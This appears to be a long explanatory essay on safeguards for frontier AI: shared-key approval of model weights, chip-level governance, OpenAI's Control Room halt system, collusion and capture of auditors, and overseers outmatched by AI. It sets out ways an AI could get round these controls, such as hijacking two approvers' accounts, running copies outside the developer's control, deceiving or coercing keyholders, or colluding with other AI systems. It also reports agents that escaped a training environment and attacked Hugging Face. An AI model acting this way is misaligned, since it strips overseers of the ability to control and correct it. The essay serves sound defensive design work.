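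The US Air Force's *Air Force Instruction 91-104 (Two-Person Concept)* (2013) makes an emergency exception to the rule, allowing one person to act alone if there is an immediate threat to people's safety or to a weapon's security. Exercises do not count as emergencies.

These locks restrain the crews but not the President, who is the "sole authority" for using American nuclear weapons under the Department of Defense's *DoDI 3150.02* (2024). The two-person rule therefore protects against a rogue officer but still requires trusting the President. A two-person rule inside an AI company has the same limit if one executive can instruct both people.

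### The ceremony for the internet's root key

The ceremonies that protect the internet's root key are a better model for AI, because they require the cooperation of some people who do not work for the organisation that runs them. The domain name system turns names such as example.org into the numerical addresses that computers use. Digital signatures let a computer detect a forged address, and these signatures form a chain that ends at one root key. A thief with that key could make false addresses look genuine.

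ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates internet names, keeps the key at two sites, in Virginia and California. Each site has seven "crypto officers", volunteers from the technical community. Filip (2023), in *Root Zone KSK ceremony*, describes four ceremonies a year, which alternate between the sites and are all on video. A ceremony goes roughly as follows:

1. A month or two beforehand, Verisign, the company that maintains the root zone, sends a file of the public keys it will use in the next quarter, as CircleID (2023) explains.
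2. Staff and guests enter the secure rooms. In the original design, by Schlyter and colleagues (2010), in *Root Zone KSK Ceremonies*, even the administrator needs an escort to reach the innermost ones.
3. Two staff members open two safes, one with the signing device and the other with the smart cards that activate it. Each officer's card is in a deposit box that takes both the officer's key and the administrator's.
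4. Someone reads out the hash of Verisign's file, and the others check that it matches the file they are about to sign.
5. Three of the seven officers' cards activate the device, which signs the file.

*Key Ceremony Roles*, by IANA, the part of ICANN that manages the root key, explains that the officers also vouch to the wider community that the ceremony was satisfactory. The signing device never connects to a network and can destroy the key if it detects tampering, according to APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025). A copy of IANA's *DNSSEC Information* page lists the published scripts, logs, photographs and independent audit reports. Two old signing devices were also due to be destroyed at Ceremony 62, scheduled for August 2026, because an old device is one more place to steal a key from. Seven other volunteers hold cards that protect the backup, and five of them would have to help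 restore it if every device failed.

Lost access has disrupted the ceremony. In February 2020, a safe would not open, and ICANN postponed the ceremony for several days until a locksmith drilled through the lock. Two months later, the pandemic kept most volunteers at home. Some mailed their deposit-box keys to ICANN's staff and watched by video, and ICANN signed enough keys for nine months instead of three. Mailing the deposit-box keys was a reasonable emergency measure, but for that day the staff held keys that were supposed to be out of their reach.

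### Two people to open the weights

Anthropic introduced two-party authorisation for access to its model weights in May 2025, as one of more than 100 security controls. It also limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. At a hypothetical limit of 10 megabytes a second, copying a trillion-parameter model stored at two bytes per parameter would take over two days. Two dishonest employees who approved each other's requests would still have to go unnoticed for that long.

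Anthropic's report on these controls describes them as protection against non-state attackers. The company's standard at the time covered basic insider threats but excluded sophisticated insiders and those working for a state. Anthropic also sets the approval rule and employs the people who apply it. The controls assume that at least one of the two approvers is honest and that nobody in charge has ordered both to approve.

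The system must also check that approvals come from different people, not just different accounts. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) note in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* that AI agents have already acquired credentials and accounts unknown to their operators. An agent that controlled two employees' accounts could request the weights from one and approve the request from the other. Requiring each approver to touch a physical device would make this much harder.

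A developer could give some of the keys to outsiders, as ICANN does. If any four of seven keys were enough, and the company held three and outsiders held four, the company couldn't move the weights alone but the outsiders could. To require both sides, the developer could split the secret into two parts and then share one part among each side. In the small example, the secret 7 is the sum of 10 and 14 modulo 17. Three managers could share the 10 and three outsiders the 14, with two of the three needed on each side.

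None of this protects a model while it is running, because the chips then hold the decrypted weights in memory, and someone who can read that memory can copy the weights without the keys.

### Chips that need several signatures

In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose sealing each AI chip in an enclosure with a second processor that checks everything entering and leaving. Weights could leave only in encrypted form, perhaps readable only by other approved chips. If someone tried to open the enclosure, it would erase its secret keys, and it could also ruin the chip by burning out tiny fuses.

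The second processor could enforce rules, such as blocking any very large computation that lacks a current licence. Its designers could let anyone from the chip's owner to a quorum of states make the rules. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) specifies that an update is valid only if enough of the stakeholders named in advance have authorised it. Threshold signatures suit this well, because the chip has to check only one ordinary signature however many stakeholders took part.

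Petrie and colleagues suggest that chips might have to install an update every three months or stop working. Under a five-of-seven rule, any three states could then halt the chips by declining to sign. Three months is too slow for an emergency, since the chips would keep running for about six weeks on average after a problem arose at a random time. Daily renewal would be faster but more likely to lapse by accident. If each state independently failed to sign 5% of the time, daily renewal would have about a 75% chance of lapsing at least once in a year, compared with 1.5% for quarterly renewal. A few days' grace would reduce that risk, but the chips would take longer to stop.

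A state that can make its own chips could leave the agreement by building ordinary ones. In Petrie and colleagues' model, states would stay if defecting gave at most a 75% chance of winning the race, if an uncoordinated race had at least a 10% chance of catastrophe, and if winning was worth no more than about 1.5 times as much as the agreement. These numbers are near the limit. If the agreement is worth 1, and losing or a catastrophe is worth 0, defecting is worth about 0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5, or 1.01. With the same odds, a government that valued winning at three times the agreement would defect.

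The sealed enclosure does not exist yet, and Petrie and colleagues expect strong physical security could take several years. They acknowledge that a worldwide system for controlling computing would have "significant potential for abuse". Requiring several rival states to approve each rule would make it harder for one of them to use the chips against its critics. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) recommends working at the same time on simpler offline licences, under which a chip needs a signed permit but no permanent connection to a regulator.

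### OpenAI's central halt system

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system, already built, that tracks the jobs running models across the company's research computers and can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), explains how the system works. AI monitors read the reasoning and actions of models in training. If a monitor finds a serious problem, it sends the job's identifier to Control Room. The next time the job requests output from the model, the software that runs the model refuses if the job no longer has permission. OpenAI is trying to remove the delay, which comes from stored copies of earlier permissions.

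The system also stops output if Control Room breaks down, or if someone switches it off or tampers with it. This is the system's best feature, because an agent that attacked Control Room would stop its own output. By November the system covered all of OpenAI's research jobs on its most advanced models.

The 35 seconds do not include the time needed to notice a problem and decide to act. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) describes an agent that reached the internet from a training environment in September. Control Room should shorten such incidents if a monitor can trigger it directly, but it would not have helped in June, when on-call staff saw an alert and let the run continue. Cutting off a model's output also does not stop programs that its agents have already started on other computers.

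Control Room is a halt system under one company's authority, and it does not give outsiders a key.

| Arrangement | What it controls | Who has to agree | Who can change the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear weapons | Launch | The President alone to order it; at least two people to carry it out | The US government |
| Internet root key | Signing the root zone's keys | Three of seven outside officers, with staff to open the safes | ICANN, under published policies |
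| Anthropic's weights | Access to the weights | Two authorised parties | Anthropic |
| Petrie and colleagues' proposal | What chips may compute | Anyone from the owner to a quorum of states | Whoever can authorise updates |
| OpenAI's Control Room | Output of models in research | OpenAI, including its monitors | OpenAI |

### Ways around the lock

A shared key cannot control copies of a model's weights that were made before the weights were encrypted or that are stored unencrypted. Colgan and colleagues set out six steps for stopping an AI system that has escaped control, from monitoring it to disconnecting a data centre from the electricity grid. The third step, shutting down the model, fails if copies are running on computers the developer does not control. Running a model takes far less computing than training it, so there are many more places to hide a copy. Disconnecting a data centre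 from the grid, the last step, is also unreliable, because backup power kept data centres running in two recent cases when they lost their grid connection. For a shared key to give much control, the developer would have to encrypt the weights from the first checkpoint onward, including backups.

A rule really requires only as many approvals as the smallest number of people who can get around it. If five people must approve a transfer but one administrator can edit the list of approvers, the real threshold is one. The proposed chips could have the same problem, since *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* would allow updates to change the rules for accepting later updates. Changing a rule should therefore take at least as many signatures as the most dangerous action it controls. Bruce Blair, a former missile officer, claimed that for years the Air Force had set the unlock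 code on its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros to avoid delaying a launch. The Air Force has denied it. If Blair was right, the people the lock was meant to restrain had disabled it without altering the hardware.

Keyholders who answer to the same employer or government can all fail at once. In June, the US government made Anthropic withdraw two models within hours, and it could also order every keyholder in its territory to sign. Seven keys held by seven American organisations would protect the weights from a dishonest company but not from the US government.

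Criminals could threaten the key holders one by one, and Colgan and colleagues warn that a capable AI system could persuade, deceive or coerce the people who would otherwise shut it down. A model with a secret loyalty might mislead all the holders just by writing the summary they rely on. A waiting period between the last signature and the transfer would give a frightened or deceived holder time to raise the alarm. It would also reduce the risk of hurried approval if somebody used the time to check the request.

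### How many people should hold a key

Whether sharing a key more widely makes theft easier depends on how many shares are needed to use it. Suppose each holder has a 5% chance a year of losing control of a share to a thief, independently of the others. With two-of-three, a thief has about a 0.7% chance of collecting enough shares in a year. With two-of-nine the chance rises to 7%, but with five-of-nine it falls to about 0.003%. Five-of-nine also works if four holders lose their shares, while nine-of-nine fails if one does.

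A share reveals nothing about the weights, but holders need to know something about the model to decide whether to sign, and that information is harder to keep secret. The root ceremony avoids this problem because the keys it signs are public, so anyone may watch. An AI company could publish the names of the organisations that hold keys, the hash of the model and the signatures, and show the test results to the holders in a secure room. The public would then know which organisations approved the model, but not whether their reasons were good. Naming individual holders would make them more accountable but also easier to threaten.

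### Different keys for starting and stopping

A nuclear weapon is safe by default, so its locks only have to prevent unauthorised use. The military also wants valid orders to work, so the locks cannot be too strict. An AI model that is already running must also be possible to stop. A single key with one threshold works badly for both starting and stopping, because a threshold high enough for a safe start would let a few key holders block a stop.

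Starting and stopping a model can require separate keys. A start would need many signatures, while a brief stop would need only one, from a person or a monitor. A thief could use a stolen stop key to interrupt the service, but not to copy the weights or restart the model.

An agent that controlled the network could block a stop order, but it could not forge a signature that permits it to continue. Permission that expires unless the holders renew it is therefore safer than a stop order alone. Control Room follows the same principle, since it does not run models when it fails. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, similarly says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any advanced reinforcement learning run. If the chips could not continue a run until outsiders signed that documentation, the requirement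 would no longer depend on OpenAI's willingness to enforce it.

Legislators are currently more interested in shutdown. In November, California published recommendations that include a power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, and three members of Congress outlined a bill, the SAFE AI Act, to let the federal government stop models that pose a "serious and immediate danger". Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* objects that neither phrase identifies the evidence that would justify a shutdown. It suggests defining concrete signals, such as a model acting outside its test environment, and naming a person and a deputy to act on them. By that standard, OpenAI's agents would have triggered an emergency in May, about six weeks before they attacked Hugging Face.

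## Collusion, capture and who checks the overseers

Naming someone to act on an emergency signal does not ensure that they will act. A supervisor could check that they do, but then somebody has to watch the supervisor. The Roman poet Juvenal raised the same problem about husbands who hired guards to watch their wives, because the guards could not be trusted either. Applied to AI, the objection is that oversight always needs a trusted party, because the chain of checkers either goes on forever or ends with someone nobody checks.

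### Guards who watch each other

In his Nobel Prize lecture in economics, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, Hurwicz (2007) agrees that an endless chain of guards would make enforcement impossible, but argues that the chain can close into a circle. Guard 1 watches a treasure, guard 2 watches guard 1, guard 3 watches guard 2, and guard 1 also watches guard 3, so there is no unwatched guard at the top.

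A circle of guards, each watching the next, works only if being watched makes a guard behave honestly. Each guard must therefore be able to see what the next one does, have a reason to report misconduct, and be able to get someone to act on the report.

Suppose guards 1 and 2 steal together. Guard 3 can still expose guard 2, and an honest replacement can then expose guard 1. One honest guard may therefore be enough, as long as the thieves do not choose the replacement. If all three guards share the treasure, no one inside the circle will stop them. Aubert and Laffont (2000), in *Multiregulation in developing countries*, warn that people who supervise one another can collude without exchanging money, by agreeing not to report each other.

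Hurwicz also describes ways to bring in someone from outside the circle. Voters can dismiss an elected official who tolerates corrupt police. Some people, called "intervenors" by Hurwicz, have both the power to stop corruption and a conscience that rules out joining it. Ambition can also end corruption without anyone involved having to be virtuous. In one agency, staff passed a share of their bribes to their supervisors, who passed a share to their own supervisors. Senior judicial officials then set up a sting that led to arrests. The officials advanced their careers and protected themselves from blame.

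Oversight of AI could be arranged in a circle, with an auditor watching the developer, a government body disciplining the auditor, and the developer able to challenge the government in court. The developer would watch the government closely for excessive harshness, but would never sue it for being too lenient. Someone who would suffer from an unsafe model, such as an insurer, a foreign government or the public, would have to watch for leniency, and would need enough published information to do so.

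Hurwicz adds that an arrangement can look stable only because its designer has ignored illegal moves. The calculations for approval votes, for example, assume that reviewers do not sell their votes. The rules hold only if breaking them is also unprofitable.

### The price of silence

In *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986), the economist Jean Tirole models an employer who hires a supervisor to gather evidence about a worker. The supervisor can hide the evidence but cannot forge it, and the worker may pay the supervisor to hide it.

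In a simplified version, let *S* be the amount that the party under inspection gains from silence. Secret payments are inefficient, so let *k* be what each dollar paid is worth to the supervisor. The supervisor will report honestly if the extra reward for reporting, *R*, satisfies

*R* ≥ *k* × *S*

Suppose hiding a failed safety test is worth $10 million to a developer. The developer disguises its bribe as a consulting contract, and the disguise and the risk of discovery make each dollar worth only 40 cents to the auditor. The developer would pay at most $10 million, which is worth $4 million to the auditor, so an honest report must leave the auditor at least $4 million better off than silence.

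A penalty can replace the reward. If a hidden result has a 20% chance of coming out later, a $20 million fine costs a dishonest auditor $4 million on average. But if silence is worth $1 billion, the required difference rises to $400 million, and no small evaluator could pay a large enough fine. Making silence less valuable or bribes harder to pay is then more practical.

Rewarding auditors for finding problems also tempts them to invent problems. Tirole assumes that evidence cannot be forged, so auditors in his model cannot do this. The assumption roughly holds for an entry in a tamper-evident log, but not for an auditor's opinion that an AI model seems deceptive.

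Another option is to keep the briber uncertain about how large a bribe is needed. Ortner and Chassang (2017), in *Making Corruption Harder*, find that an employer can benefit from varying monitors' rewards at random and telling only the monitors what they are. Suppose an auditor's silence is worth $4 million to a developer and the auditor receives the full value of any bribe. If every auditor earns $3 million for reporting a fault, the developer can buy silence by offering slightly more. If half of them earn $1 million and half earn $5 million, the average reward is the same, but bribing half the auditors would now cost more than their silence is worth, and the developer does not know which half. Ortner and Chassang caution that whether random rewards are best depends on what each side already knows.

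A developer could also pay an auditor not to investigate. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, distinguish this from paying to misreport a finding, and conclude that an employer can ignore this kind of collusion if supervision is cheap and likely to produce information. Either condition may fail for a deep audit of an AI company. The agreement might look like an ordinary contract with a narrow scope, and there would be no suppressed finding for anyone to discover later.

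Threats can silence evaluators, just as bribes can. Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2014), in *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing*, argue that a regulator who acts on every complaint makes retaliation easier, because the action reveals that someone complained. Suppose an evaluator has a 10% chance of complaining in any year. If the regulator inspects only after complaints, an inspection proves that the evaluator complained. If it inspects after 80% of complaints and also in 20% of the years without one, an inspection means only a 31% chance that there was a complaint. This helps protect the evaluator, but the regulator ignores some genuine warnings and makes some unnecessary inspections.

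### Splitting what each overseer knows

*Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (Laffont and Martimort, 1999) shows that dividing tasks and information among several self-interested regulators can make capture harder, because each regulator knows less and so has less to offer in a corrupt deal.

Suppose one regulator sees a developer's training logs and another sees its monitoring records. The first finds a fault in the training. Hiding the fault is worth $10 million to a developer with sound monitoring, because the model would then pass. It is worth only $2 million if the monitoring has also failed, because the second regulator will probably stop the model anyway. The first regulator can't tell which case it faces, so the largest bribe it can demand and be sure of getting is $2 million. A single regulator with both sets of records would know when it could demand $10 million.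 If each dollar of a bribe is worth 40 cents to the regulator who takes it, a single regulator would have to be paid $4 million more for reporting the fault than for staying silent. Dividing the records between two regulators lowers that to $0.8 million.

Laffont and Martimort's result applies to offers that the firm would accept whatever its circumstances. A bolder regulator could demand $10 million and risk a refusal, but a developer that refused could report the demand.

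Aubert and Laffont give a further reason to separate regulators. When one regulator reports honestly, the other's silence becomes less valuable, so it is harder to corrupt both. They also identify the argument's main weakness: it assumes the regulators do not collude with each other. Two regulators who pool everything they know are equivalent to one. If the regulators hide information from each other, they find it harder to agree on a corrupt deal, so separation still helps, though less.

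The same economists find that poorer countries often have more to gain from separating regulators but more trouble enforcing the separation. They suggest starting with a centralised body where skilled regulators are scarce. AI oversight has a similar shortage of skilled evaluators. METR already reviews both Anthropic and OpenAI, and splitting its work among three new organisations might produce three weak evaluators whose staff all know one another.

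Splitting information between regulators can also hide a fault that shows up only when someone reads both sets of records together. As one compromise, each regulator could submit a sealed finding before seeing the other's, and a third body could compare the findings and then examine all the records. By then, neither regulator could take a bribe to keep quiet about what it had already reported.

### Testing the checkers with planted faults

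An auditor may also be lazy without being corrupt. Rahman (2012), in *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?*, studies how to pay a monitor when checking takes effort and only the monitor sees the result. In the opening example of the working version, Rahman (2010), Ann owns a restaurant and hires Bob to compare the till with the bills every night. If Ann pays Bob a flat wage, he has no reason to lie but no reason to check either. If she pays him a bonus for each mismatch he reports, he can report one every night without checking.

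Ann's solution is to secretly take money from the till on some nights. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he reports none. Bob has to count the money to know which answer will earn his wage. Airport security uses a similar test when it projects images of bombs onto inspectors' X-ray screens.

Suppose that in an AI audit, an outside body plants a fault in 10% of the cases it sends to an auditor, and that checking a case properly costs the auditor $100,000. The body pays the auditor $1.2 million for reporting a planted fault and about $133,000 for correctly reporting that there is none.

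| What the auditor does | Average pay | Average profit |
|---|---|---|
| Checks and reports the truth | $240,000 | $140,000 |
| Reports a fault every time without checking | $120,000 | $120,000 |
| Reports no fault every time without checking | $120,000 | $120,000 |

The reward for finding a fault has to be large because planted faults are rare. Otherwise the auditor could do well by always reporting that everything was fine.

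Whoever plants a fault knows it is there, so planted faults, unlike the re-checks in Gujarat, do not depend on two teams getting the same measurement.

The restaurant contract would need one change to suit AI. If a waiter steals on a night when Ann took nothing, Bob loses his wage by reporting the theft. That does not matter in Rahman's model, where workers who expect to be checked behave well. But AI systems have many faults that nobody planted, so the contract would also have to pay auditors the full reward for any real fault they could demonstrate.

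Rahman also uses the model to address the regress of guardians. If a monitor cuts corners in a way that makes its reports less informative, planted violations can expose the shortcut and the employer can penalize it under the contract. If nobody could ever distinguish the results from those of proper monitoring, the shortcut still does the monitor's job. Under fairly general conditions, the employer therefore does not need a further monitor for each monitor.

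This answer still relies on Ann to plant the violations fairly and pay what she promised. She has a good reason to, because the money in the till is hers. A developer testing its own auditors would have no such reason, so an insurer or a public body with something to lose from a bad audit would be a better choice to run the tests.

The scheme also fails if someone warns the monitor. Rahman acknowledges that a worker told to misbehave could tell the monitor, and both could then avoid their work. Someone at the developer would probably have to help plant a fault in the developer's records, and that person could tip off the auditor. The testing body could reduce this risk by planting faults in a copy of the records after the developer has handed them over.

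The developer should also file a sealed list of its planted faults before the audit starts. Without one, it could claim that a real fault the auditors found was part of the test.

A planted fault need not be dangerous. Testers can add a false log entry to check whether auditors read the logs, though this does not test whether the auditors would recognise a disloyal model. To test that, they would need to train a separate copy of the model to be disloyal, and nobody could use that copy for real work.

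### Favours that are not bribes

The parties who oversee AI companies can come to depend on them even if no one offers a bribe. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, but it needs access to models that only the developers can provide. Continued access is a legal favour that may be very valuable to an evaluator, and a developer gives up little by granting it. In terms of Tirole's condition, almost none of the favour's value is lost in the transfer.

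*Frontier AI Auditing* reports that developers usually grant access through individually negotiated contracts, whose terms outsiders rarely see, and that developers can strongly influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication. It recommends standard terms to stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. Under such terms, a developer also could not reward one evaluator with access that it owed to every qualified evaluator.

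Firms can also legally reward lenient regulators with jobs. De Chiara and Schwarz (2023), in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, explain why a firm might prefer offering a future job to paying a bribe. Bribes are secret, but regulators still in office can see former colleagues in well-paid jobs at the firm and infer that it rewards leniency, without the firm ever discussing it with them. AI evaluators could face the same incentive, since many could earn far more at the companies they assess.

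De Chiara and Schwarz find that restricting a regulator's job moves according to what they reported usually works better than banning those moves completely. For example, an evaluator who wrote a favourable review of a developer might have to wait two years before joining it, while one who wrote a critical review could join at once. This would remove the reward for leniency without forcing every evaluator to give up a career in industry. But it might tempt an evaluator who wanted to leave soon to write an unfairly harsh review, so it would work best for findings that others can check.

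Governments can be captured by the AI companies they buy from. In 2025 the US Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. A department that relies on a model would be worse off if a regulator withdrew it, so the department may press for leniency. Dependence can also make officials harsher towards a company that refuses to allow a use the government wants, as in Anthropic's dispute with the US military.

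Being a customer does give a government some leverage. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends making audits a condition of public contracts, with especially strong requirements in areas such as health and defence. A developer that wanted the contract would then have to accept an audit even if no law required one. But the department that most wants the model may also be the one judging whether the audit was good enough.

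Estache and Martimort, in *Politics, transaction costs, and the design of regulatory institutions*, advise treating a government as many bodies, each with its own constituency, rather than as a single actor. The agency that judges a model should therefore be separate from the agency that buys it, and the two should report to different ministers. A president who wants the model in use can still overrule both, so a court or a foreign regulator that does not use the model would be a more independent check.

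### Overseers who share a few AI models

Overseers may also depend on the same AI. If an evaluator, an accreditation body and a government agency all use one model to search a developer's logs, they could all miss the same fault. Using models from different companies would only partly help, because those models make some of the same mistakes.

The problem is worse if the developer under review made the model. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that AI could summarise or analyse material too sensitive to show auditors directly. That could allow much deeper audits, but it would also let whoever controls the model decide what the auditors learn.

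Auditors could limit this dependence by choosing the summarising model themselves and having someone with security clearance read a random sample of the original documents. For other work, an overseer could run an openly available model on its own computers. This model might be less capable than the developer's latest one, but the developer could not alter it between audits. The overseer could measure the difference in ability by planting faults and comparing how many each model finds.

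### When AI far exceeds its overseers

These remedies assume that overseers can recognise a bad report or a rigged test once they have the evidence. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that overseers will lose this ability if AI far exceeds them, and that several checks will then fail together. Rost says theories of government assume that rulers and the people they rule have roughly comparable minds.

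Central banks show how checks work when overseers are about as capable as those they oversee. If a bank explains its decisions poorly, legislators can still question its officials, compare inflation with the target and replace the governor, so a weakness in one check doesn't disable the others. Overseers of a vastly more capable AI might be unable to follow its reasoning, judge its answers to their questions or enforce a penalty it could evade, because all three checks depend on their ability to evaluate the AI for themselves.

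Rost distinguishes opaque reasoning, which people lack the tools to read, from incomprehensible reasoning, which people could not follow even with full access. Better research tools might solve the first problem but not the second.

Part of this conclusion follows from Rost's definition of a "radical" gap in ability, which is one where overseers can no longer evaluate the AI well enough for the usual checks to work. The argument does not establish when AI will reach that point, or for which tasks. Rost's main case is also a single AI with legal authority over people, though Rost expects the same pattern wherever AI improves faster than the tools for understanding it.

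The strongest reply is that checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. Finding the factors of 8,051 by dividing it by one prime after another takes 23 attempts, but anyone told that they are 83 and 97 can confirm it with one multiplication. For numbers with many hundreds of digits, no ordinary computer can complete the search, but the multiplication still takes an instant. The checker does not need to be as clever as whoever found the answer, or to know how they found it. Debate between AI systems is meant to extend this advantage to harder questions.

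The reply works well when people have set a clear test in advance, such as whether a program meets a precise specification or whether an agent contacted a forbidden address. It works less well for safety. A critic can often prove that a model has a particular flaw, but proving it has none may require examining everything it could do. A specification can also leave out something important. Rost adds that a very capable AI could learn to influence the measurements people use to judge it, and might be the only party able to tell whether those measurements still captured what people cared about.

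Planted faults are also limited to what people can think of, so a monitor that finds them all may still miss a subtler fault devised by a more capable AI.

Rost's claim that penalties fail along with the other checks seems too strong for some designs. If a model can run only while several people keep renewing its permission, they can stop it without understanding its reasoning. They could even agree to let the permission expire because they cannot understand it. The model might still persuade them to renew, or escape to computers that the permission does not control, but their inability to evaluate its work does not automatically lead to either failure.

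Several AI systems with different aims could also check one another, which Rost acknowledges might help. This would be a version of Hurwicz's circle with AI systems as the guards. People would not have to match the systems' abilities if each system had a reason to expose the others and could produce evidence simple enough for people to verify. But the systems could still agree not to report one another, or all miss the same problem.

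Rost suggests restricting an AI's authority to areas where people can judge the results. A developer could let agents write software that has to pass tests chosen by people, but have people decide whether a successor model's training was safe. Rost expects constant pressure to relax such limits. Each time the AI does better than people at one task, handing over the next will look reasonable, and an emergency could speed this up. The share of Anthropic's research that Claude leads grew rapidly in 2026, which suggests how quickly such handovers can happen.
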